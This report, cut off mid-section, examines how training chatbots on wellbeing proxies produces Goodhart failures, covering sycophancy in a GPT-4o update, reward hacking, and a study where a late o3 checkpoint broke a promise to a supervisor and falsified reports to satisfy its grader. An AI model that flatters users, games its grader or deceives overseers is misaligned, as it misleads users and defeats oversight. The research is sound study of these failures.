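# Goodhart effects of training chatbots on measures of user wellbeing

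## Wellbeing measures as training objectives

Developers train chatbots by scoring their replies and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score has mostly reflected approval, such as which of two replies a rater preferred or whether a user pressed a thumbs-up button. Some researchers now want it to reflect the user's wellbeing, meaning how well the person's life goes over time rather than how they feel during a chat. Wellbeing can't be measured directly during training, so any score will be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, which here is the user's wellbeing. When training pushes a proxy up, its correlation with the target can weaken or even reverse. This is called a Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

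Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give an example of how this could happen in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. A user keeps asking a chatbot about someone whose romantic signals are ambiguous, and each time it answers with something like "They're probably just busy". Any one of these answers may well be true, and a rater would probably prefer it to a blunter one. But after some weeks the user has put off an honest look at the situation, and no score has gone down, because each score covered only one reply. The example is hypothetical but plausible. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that Claude sometimes helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

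### The training loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on good example replies written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an update makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times.

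In this framing, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to each possible reply *y* to a prompt *x*. Training searches for the policy whose replies get the highest average score *r*(*x*, *y*), and each update uses only that score. If a frank reply to the worried user scores 0.6 and a soothing one scores 0.7, training shifts probability toward the soothing reply, regardless of why it scored higher.

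People can't score every reply by hand, so developers usually have them compare a smaller set of replies and train a reward model to predict their choices. Some set-ups use no human raters. For relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written account of how Claude should behave.

The grader that scores a chatbot's replies during training is imperfect. Lambert argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how useful a chatbot is in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, reports a problem closely related to wellbeing. A model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to undermine the user's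 own judgment. Training for wellbeing replaces this grader with another and leaves the rest of the training loop unchanged.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering monetary quantities that had a stable relationship to it, but the relationships broke down once the banks relied on them. Goodhart generalized from this in 1975, writing that an observed regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted by Lambert). The better-known version, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits to Strathern, came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is what this report calls the proxy.) Machine learning meets Strathern's condition by definition, because training a model means improving a number.

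A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a score can look sound and still fail. Take a prompt with three possible replies, A, B and C. Before training, the model gives A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature, on which A and B score 0.2 and 0.3 while C scores 1.0. The rewards come to:

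- A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- B: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48
- C: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64

This reward would look satisfactory to anyone who checked it against ordinary output, because A beats B on both counts and C rarely appears. Average acceptability before training is 0.74. Training that only eliminated B would raise it to 0.88, but training until the model always gave the top-scoring reply would leave only C and lower acceptability to 0.4. For the user with the ambiguous romance, C might be a reply saying with total confidence that the other person is in love.

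According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes a policy toward replies that were rare in the grader's training data, where superficial marks of quality can dominate the score. The result is overoptimization, which means training past the point where a higher proxy score still means a better result. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of what the training was meant to improve.

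El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, with long tails favouring a Goodhart effect.

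The risk of Goodhart effects also depends on how a developer uses a measure. The risk is lowest when the measure is used only to observe, as in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab that included a controlled trial. A developer can also use the measure to choose between finished models. This creates some pressure toward models that score well partly because of the measure's errors, and picking such a model becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. Training on the measure applies that pressure at every update.

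In April 2025, OpenAI used user approval both to train a model and to help decide whether to launch it. It trained an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. It then launched the update largely because users in a small comparison test had liked it, although some expert testers had said that it "felt" slightly off. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update for sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. It does show that user approval is a poor launch check for a model that has already been trained on it.

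### Five families of proxy

Measures of wellbeing that could serve as a reward differ mainly in what they record and how long they wait.

| Family | What goes on record | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings and questionnaires | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down; answers about how the chat felt or whether it helped | During the chat or just after | Whatever the user finds out later; users who don't respond |
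| Simulated users' emotion scores | The mood of a language model that plays the user | At each turn, or at the end of an invented chat | Any effect on a life, since no person is involved |
| Clinician-written rubrics | Whether a reply has features that experts listed as wanted or unwanted | On each reply or transcript, often through an automated grader | Whether those features help this user; anything off the list |
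| Time spent, or signs of reliance | Minutes, active days, messages; phrases that suggest dependence | Continuously, from usage logs and transcripts | Why the person uses the chatbot, and what the use displaces |
| Outcomes weeks later | Loneliness, regret, life satisfaction, progress toward a goal | Days to months after the chat | Which reply made the difference; people who drop out |

amandango, in *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, a proposal to rank chatbots publicly by their users' own reports, describes the trade-off behind the table. Data on people's lives over many years would be ideal and is hard to get. Automated tests of model behaviour are easy to run, but somebody then has to show that the behaviour goes with wellbeing. amandango's compromise is a short questionnaire after each chat, which asks how the chat made the person feel, whether they feel more able to make their own choices, and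 how far they got what they came for.

There is some reason to doubt that reports this early track wellbeing well. Anthropic looked at conversations that Claude's users had chosen to rate, and picked out those with the potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These got more thumbs-up than the baseline. Where the text suggested that the user had gone on to act, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted, approval fell below the baseline. That would seem to argue for simply asking later. But users who had taken on false beliefs and apparently acted on them kept rating their conversations favourably, so delay doesn't rescue a self-report from someone who is still mistaken. (Thumbs are a coarser instrument than amandango's questionnaire, and people who press them aren't typical users.)

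Rubrics and simulated users avoid the wait altogether. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues combine the two in a tool for evaluating models. They turned expert knowledge and existing benchmarks into 809 criteria, each marked as beneficial or harmful. They then ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had a language model judge the transcripts. The majority of human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is decent evidence that it applies the criteria much as experts would. However, simulated conversations can't establish whether a model that meets the criteria leaves people better off.

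Time spent is the easiest measure to record, but apparently a weak indicator of wellbeing. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a survey of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used it. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the survey, reports that people who used AI deliberately scored better on all four wellbeing measures. The strongest correlation, 0.36, was with how they saw themselves. Hours, active days and number of conversations showed no clear relationship with wellbeing.

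Signs of emotional reliance (attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing) are closer to what a wellbeing measure should capture. Anthropic has an automated classifier that detects statements such as "I can't get through my day without you". It flagged severe dependency in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Such a classifier relies on what people type, so it can miss those who depend on a chatbot without saying so.

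Delayed outcomes are the measures closest to the target. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group was less lonely at the end (a coefficient of −0.10, *p* = 0.03) and still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI (−0.16, *p* = 0.02). This differs somewhat from the survey, in which the amount of use hardly mattered, but the two results are compatible because a survey compares people who differ in many other ways, and giving up AI entirely is different from using it somewhat less. For training, the time and number of people the trial required matter more than its result. It took a month and several hundred people to learn about the effect of having an AI assistant, and it could not show which of two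 replies was better, a judgment that a training run needs repeatedly.

### The case for optimizing wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues accept most of these difficulties and still argue that developers should try. They accept user approval as an objective for code or summaries, where a user can tell at once whether the answer was good. With personal advice, users find out only later whether it was good, and what they want to hear is often not what will help them. They may also act on the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. By Anderson and colleagues' account of the same work, the advice did not improve their wellbeing. People trust a therapist or a mentor partly because that person will say unwelcome things, and training a model on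 next-turn approval discourages it from doing so.

Perhaps the best argument for training on wellbeing measures is that no neutral option exists. Companies already optimize for approval, engagement or retention, which affects users' wellbeing without anyone auditing the effect. A developer who declines to measure wellbeing because it is hard to measure is still training on the existing objective.

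The obstacle is what reinforcement-learning researchers call credit assignment. Suppose the user with the ambiguous romance says in the tenth week, "I wish I'd seen it sooner." Dozens of replies came before that remark, and it doesn't show which of them training should make less frequent. Training therefore tends to optimize for whatever signal is plentiful. Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to get a longer-range signal, some of which require far more resources than others.

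One way to train a chatbot for user wellbeing is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, inviting them to take another person's perspective, or keeping emotional support separate from endorsement. Someone still has to check these markers against outcomes that matter. Another way, which takes more resources, is to compare whole interaction histories and prefer those that end in less regret or more clarity for the user.

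An intermediate option is to use a value model, which forecasts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Each reply earns the change in the forecast that follows it, and a final reward adds the difference between the true outcome *R* and the last forecast. The intermediate forecasts cancel, so the total reward is *R* − *V*₀, where *V*₀ is the forecast before the chatbot's first reply. No reply can change *V*₀, so the policy that is best under these frequent rewards is also best under *R* alone. This technique, called potential-based shaping, solves the problem of sparse feedback but not the harder problem of deciding what *R* is and observing it. If the forecast is used in place of *R*, it becomes another proxy.

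The proposal is fairly modest. Companies would offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing, and the ordinary assistant could stay as it is. Within the new mode, the user would pick a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. The chatbot would briefly justify any pushback by citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. It would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated reassurance-seeking. In the romance example, it might point out that the same question keeps coming back and ask whether the user would like a different mode.

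### Paternalism and measurement

Anderson and colleagues agree that there is a real concern that a chatbot trained to improve people's lives will impose somebody's idea of a good life on them. They propose to address it with choice, reversibility and openness about objectives. They concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface framing still steer people, and they want those audited too.

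Letting users choose a chatbot's role helps somewhat, but agreeing to a role is different from agreeing to the measure used to train it. Someone who picks the coach has accepted disagreement, but probably doesn't know which score the company trained it to raise. Anderson and colleagues would have providers disclose what each mode optimizes. This helps only if providers name the specific proxy, because "long-term wellbeing" and "answers to a short survey after two weeks" are different objectives. The people who most want reassurance may also be the least inclined to choose a coach.

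In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue for AI systems that stay safe and also actively support human flourishing, in ways that users help to define. Like Anderson and colleagues, they observe that what people prefer can differ from what is good for them, since people may prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to real understanding. On paternalism, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to hold them to their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals. They also warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximize.

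Theories of wellbeing define it as pleasure and life satisfaction, getting what one wants, having goods such as friendship and autonomy, or exercising human capacities. A developer who favors pleasure will measure mood, while one who favors capacities will measure what users can now do unaided. These measures can change independently. Huxiu reports that when Anthropic surveyed 624 of its respondents again after six months, their sense of competence had fallen from 4.21 to 4.12, the only statistically significant decline among the wellbeing measures. The drop can't be attributed to AI because there was no comparison group, but a questionnaire about life satisfaction alone would not have detected it.

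The other main objection is that long-term measurement won't work. Follow-up surveys yield sparse data, the people who answer them may be unrepresentative, and collecting such data at scale could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that the current alternative is optimizing for engagement and retention. They propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a chat, with minimal data collection and privacy protection, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale where those fit. Companies would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only after someone had validated them. The argument is persuasive as a case for preferring these surveys to engagement metrics, but it gives less reason to expect the answers to stay informative once chatbots are trained on them.

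Laukkonen and colleagues also face the problem that large-scale data over long periods is hard to collect, so they too look for short-term signs that predict long-term flourishing. Examples are a shift in the user's sense of autonomy, competence or connection to others, and whether a person who got help with a task also learned to do it alone next time. These are more thoughtful proxies than a thumbs-up, and researchers can test whether they predict how people fare later. But that test would use chats with models whose training had not rewarded the signs, and a correlation found under those conditions is the kind that Goodhart expected to break down once the measure becomes a target.

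## Four ways a measure of wellbeing fails under optimization

A measure of wellbeing can stop tracking wellbeing for several reasons, and a fix for one may do nothing for another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of failure. Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure. Extremal failure occurs when optimization pushes the measure into a range where nobody has observed its relation to the goal. Causal failure occurs when someone changes the measure without changing the goal. Adversarial failure occurs when another agent exploits the measure for its own goals.

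In their formal set-up, a system has possible states *s*, each with a true value *G*(*s*) that the decision-maker can't observe and a proxy value *M*(*s*) that they can. The decision-maker accepts only states where *M*(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*, and optimizing harder means raising *c*. For a chatbot, a state is a reply and its consequences, *G* is the effect on the user's wellbeing, and *M* is the reply's score. This selection is enough to cause regressional and extremal failure. Causal failure also requires the decision-maker to intervene in the system, and adversarial failure requires a second agent.

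### Regressional failure

Choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy *M* as the goal *G* plus normally distributed noise *N*.

Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 replies to someone who has just lost their job, and sends the one that a reward model scores highest. Each reply's true value to the person, *G*, is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise *N* is a separate draw from the same distribution. It might reflect a turn of phrase that the reward model's raters happened to like. The winner's expected true value takes three steps to work out:

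1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so *M* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.
3. *G* and *N* vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.8.

A reply picked at random would be worth 0 on average, so the selection helped a lot. But the score overstates the benefit by a factor of two, and a perfect measure would have found a reply worth 2.5. With more drafts, the winner's score and its true value move further apart:

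| Drafts | Average score of the winner | Its average true value | True value if the measure were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When the goal and the noise are both normal with a mean of zero, the expected true value is the score multiplied by Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*N*)). If the noise had nine times the variance of the goal, only a tenth of each score would be real. This fraction is always positive, so under these conditions a higher score still means a better reply in expectation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a separate "gold" reward model stood in for the truth, true quality eventually fell as the proxy rose. They concluded that noise of this well-behaved kind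 couldn't be the whole explanation. (Errors with long tails can behave worse, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved.)

The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that a definition that included it would be very broad. The objection to the name is fair, since the proxy still works here, only less well than it appears to. But the effect matters if a developer presents the winning score as evidence of benefit.

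Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, think this type is the easiest to beat and advise "just use Bayes!", which means shrinking each score according to how noisy it is. Suppose reply A scores 3.0 with a noise variance of 1, and reply B scores 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.25. Their expected true values are 3.0 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 and 2.5 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.0, so B is the better choice. But when all the scores are equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change which reply ranks first, so the developer gets a more accurate estimate but loses as much value as before. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that regressional failure is unavoidable because no proxy is exact.

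A better measure recovers some of the loss. Averaging four ratings of each reply cuts the noise variance to a quarter if the raters' errors are independent, and the top-rated of 100 replies is then worth about 2.2 rather than 1.8. But if all four raters like flattery, averaging doesn't remove that shared error.

### Extremal failure

A measure can also be accurate for ordinary replies and badly wrong for extreme ones. Validation, meaning telling people that their feelings or choices make sense, is a plausible example. Suppose that a reply containing an amount *v* of validation changes the user's wellbeing by *v* − 0.1*v*². Each increase in validation then helps less than the last, and beyond *v* = 5 more validation lowers wellbeing. Suppose also that the reward model learned from replies in which *v* was 0, 1, 2 or 3. The best straight line through those four points is 0.1 + 0.7*v*, which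 is off by only 0.1 at each of them.

| Validation (*v*) | Predicted benefit | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 8.5 | −2.4 |

This reward model would test well on ordinary replies. But training on it would keep increasing *v* past the point where validation stops helping, and then past the point where it does net harm. Bayesian shrinkage wouldn't prevent this, because the error comes from the shape of the line, not from random scatter around it.

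Manheim and Garrabrant call this form model insufficiency. A simplified relation fits the observed range, but the terms it leaves out become important outside that range. In the other form, a change in regime, the true relation changes beyond some point. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. A seven-point satisfaction scale has a similar limit, since a user who has already answered seven can't report further improvement. People's behaviour can change regime too. Warm words may only comfort a user until the user takes them as encouragement to act, perhaps by quitting a job or sending a message. After that, the effect of the words depends on what happens as a result of the action.

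Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. They find extremal failure harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal failure was the main cause of the eventual fall in quality in their experiments. Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

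One remedy is to keep the policy close to the kinds of reply that people have already judged. Another is to collect fresh feedback as the replies change and retrain the reward model on it. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining at intervals reduces the loss they attribute mostly to extremal failure but does not change the regressional loss. For wellbeing, the fresh feedback would have to reflect how people fare later. Users who enjoy a reply with *v* = 10 would rate it highly, so retraining on their immediate reactions would extend the faulty line instead of correcting it.

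### Causal failure

Suppose a developer finds that people who chat for longer have lower wellbeing, and decides to reward short sessions. The pattern might exist only because lonely people chat more and are also worse off:

```
                 loneliness
                /          \
               v            v
     hours of chatting    lower wellbeing
```

No arrow runs from chatting to wellbeing in this graph. Once the developer limits sessions, the limit determines the hours and loneliness no longer does. That removes one arrow and leaves the harmful one in place:

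```
                 loneliness
                           \
                            v
     hours of chatting    lower wellbeing
               ^
               |
       developer's limit
```

Let loneliness *L* be standard normal, let hours be *L* plus standard normal noise, and let wellbeing be −*L* plus separate standard normal noise. Hours and wellbeing then have a correlation of −0.5. Among people whose hours are −2, well below the average of 0, expected wellbeing is 1. But if the developer sets everyone's hours to −2, expected wellbeing stays at 0. The original finding is correct and could help identify people who need support, but it doesn't predict the effect of limiting hours.

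The real graph probably has more arrows. Zhao and colleagues' trial suggests that using AI assistants contributes to loneliness in at least some cases. If chatting relieves loneliness for other people, limiting it would hurt them. A chatbot could also shorten sessions by being cold, which would reduce hours of use without reducing loneliness.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways an intervention can break the link between a measure and its goal. First, it can act on a cause that the two share. If a chatbot helps people sleep, both their mood during chats and their lives may improve, but once everyone sleeps well, mood during chats is a weaker guide to who is doing well. Second, an intervention can act on something between the goal and the measure. Suppose wellbeing makes people write cheerfully, and a classifier scores how cheerful their writing is. A chatbot that jokes until users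 write cheerfully raises the score without improving their wellbeing. Third, an intervention can set the measure directly, as when a chatbot asks for a thumbs-up.

Measures based on features of the reply can also fail this way. Gao and colleagues suggest that long answers might be better only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case training for length adds words without adding information. Similarly, attentive listeners ask follow-up questions, but training a chatbot on a rubric that rewards such questions may teach it to ask them without making it more attentive.

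Optimizing the proxy less hard doesn't help here, because changing it by any amount has no effect on wellbeing. The developer needs an experiment that changes the proxy for randomly chosen users and measures their wellbeing later. Zhao and colleagues ran such an experiment on access to AI assistants as a whole, but session length, cheerful wording and follow-up questions would each need a separate trial.

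### Adversarial failure

Adversarial failure, in the original sense, involves another agent who knows about the measure and has different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known case is the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India. The British authorities paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill for the reward. Formally, the reward adds the authorities' measure to the agent's existing goals. The agent then looks for another factor that affects the measure, one that the authorities overlooked or assumed would stay constant.

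In the public ranking of chatbots by user reports that amandango proposes, a company could improve its position by showing the questionnaire only after cheerful chats. The timing would affect the answers in a way the ranking didn't account for, and users would be no better off. An independent body could prevent this by choosing the chats at random, though companies might then find another trick.

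*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. The objection is partly right, because the agent does its damage through the other three mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant note that it can worsen the noise, push the system to extremes or intervene causally. But the category is still of some use because an agent, unlike noise, can adapt to a repair.

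The other agent may also be the trained model. Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and in 2022 they judged the models in their experiments too weak to do so. Most reward hacking doesn't require such manipulation. If flattering replies score well, training makes flattery more frequent whether or not the model has any internal representation of a grader. In the adversarial case, the model has such a representation and acts on what it predicts the grader will reward. Researchers can test for this, because changing the model's representation of the grader would change its behavior.

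### Testing whether a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed such a test at OpenAI and the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal it, because a model that follows the grader and one that serves the user act alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

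Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated some fact as true. This is harder than stating the fact in a prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve a prompt or detect that it is being tested. The documents described only what various parties prefer and never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

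Instilling a single belief isn't enough. A model that learns of the grader's taste for a certain coding style, and then adopts the style, may have inferred that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature *f* and the other party prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

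grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when the other party prefers *f*)

A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The team ran the test on several checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They started with neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model sided with the grader more and more over the run. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

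They then did the same with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two. In the evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete the task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

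| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward task completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because the documents made honesty more salient in general, so the differences are more informative than the individual rates. A second evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, which the team selected as an illustration, a late checkpoint reasons, "Would grader mark that as a pass?", then makes the promise and breaks it.

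There is decent evidence that the gap measures what it should. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average gap for a coding-style feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The finding about training is less secure because it comes from one run of one model family, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Some documents may also have been more convincing than others, which could bias any single gap but wouldn't explain why the gap grew between the early and late checkpoints.

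These tests covered coding and honesty tasks, and none involved a wellbeing grader. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting. They suggest that in ordinary chat a model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction, but that it might reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. It is therefore unclear whether a chatbot trained on a wellbeing score would come to follow its grader in this sense.

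The same design could help answer this question. One copy of a chatbot would learn that its grader rewards referring upset users to a therapist while users prefer to talk the problem through, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy referred users much more often than the second, that would mean the referrals depend more on the score than on what users want.

This kind of failure would be hard to fix. The standard response to a faulty proxy is to add training cases in which the proxy and the goal diverge. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward in the new cases still gets a high score, so training doesn't penalize the reward-seeking. The model may do well in safety evaluations for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking throughout training, but acknowledge that future models may learn to recognize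 the implanted beliefs.

### Are proxies themselves the problem?

All four mechanisms require a proxy, but a proxy is useful when the true value is too complicated to measure, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Neth discusses the philosopher Nguyen's objection to proxies themselves, which is that simplified metrics distort the values they replace. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but asks when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

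Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with several good features that all draw on a limited budget, and a proxy that includes only some of them. Maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it would free up budget for an included feature, and the proxy could rise further.

Neth's example has two features, happiness and beauty. For a chatbot, these could be how comforted users feel (*x*) and how well they cope on their own (*y*). The true value is *x* + *y*, and the budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best outcome is *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. A developer who maximizes comfort alone ends up at *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if users started at (3, 3), but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if they started at (2, 2).

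Whether maximizing a proxy does harm therefore depends partly on the starting point. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some uncounted feature is currently above its minimum and every outcome in which it falls to the minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. Wellbeing seems likely to meet the condition, since most people have friendships and skills that chat scores don't measure, and losing them entirely would be worse than leaving the chatbot unimproved. However, the theorem covers only the end point of optimization, not how soon the harm begins, and a chatbot has only limited control over anyone's friendships.

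*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, not of the optimizer's intent. This describes regressional, extremal and causal failure well. It fits Højmark and colleagues' results less well, because the optimizer's dispositions also mattered there. An early and a late checkpoint responded very differently to the same information about a grader.

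Proxies also don't always fail badly. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that selecting on any imperfect proxy creates pressure that tends to make it a worse approximation of the goal, but that the failure is often only partial. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent moves around. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for chatbots, but it shows that a decline isn't inevitable. Their analysis also implies that a decline is less likely when the proxy is close to the true reward.

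In a 2023 account of John and colleagues' work, the University of Bonn mentions competitive markets as one limit on the damage, because a firm whose internal metrics led it to make unusable products wouldn't survive. Markets probably limit the damage less for wellbeing, since misled but satisfied users, like those Anthropic found, may well keep paying.

Part of the fault may also lie with the target, since no improvement in measurement would settle which theory of wellbeing is right.

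The evidence seems to favor Neth's more moderate conclusion that using a proxy may be fine if nobody optimizes it too hard. But as Neth concedes, it is hard to know when the proxy has started to fail, since that requires some information about the thing the developer couldn't measure.

### Which remedy reaches which failure

A developer can get some of that information by comparing the training score with a separate measure of wellbeing. If the separate measure rises more slowly than the score, noise may be enough to explain the gap. If it doesn't move, the developer has probably been changing a symptom. If it rises and then falls, ordinary noise can't be the cause, and extremal failure is more likely. These are rough guides, because the types of failure often occur together and a reward-seeking model could produce any of the three patterns.

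| Type | What goes wrong | Remedy that can reach it | What the remedy can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Part of a high score is luck | Less noisy measures; shrinking noisy scores; scoring the winner again with fresh raters | Mistakes that all the raters share |
| Extremal | The score and wellbeing come apart in replies nobody has tested | Staying close to familiar replies; collecting later outcomes for new kinds of reply | Errors already present in familiar replies |
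| Causal | The score changes and wellbeing doesn't | Randomized trials of whether changing the proxy changes wellbeing; a new proxy if it doesn't | People and conditions outside the trial |
| Adversarial: another agent | A company or person manipulates the measurement | Independent data collection, with chats chosen at random | Tricks that nobody has thought of |
| Adversarial: the trained model | The model acts on its beliefs about the grader | Contrastive tests throughout training; measures that the model has no means of recognizing as grading | A model that detects the test |

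## Raising what users report instead of how they fare

The obvious way to find out how a chatbot's users are doing is to ask them. A short question is easy to ask, and people know things about their lives that transcripts don't record. During training, though, the chatbot writes much of the conversation just before users answer, and it is rewarded for writing anything that raises the wellbeing they report, whether or not their lives improve.

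### What an answer contains

Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how their lives are going. As a rough model:

answer = 5 + (*B* − *S*) + *M* + *D*

Here *B* is how well the person believes their life is going, *S* is the standard they compare it with, *M* is their current mood, and *D* is how much they shift their answer towards what they think the questioner wants. Actual wellbeing affects the answer mainly through *B*. Someone who thinks their life matches their standard, and who is in an ordinary mood, answers 5. If a chat lifts their mood by 1, lowers their standard by 1, and adds 0.5 by suggesting that a high answer is wanted, they answer 7.5 even though their life hasn't changed.

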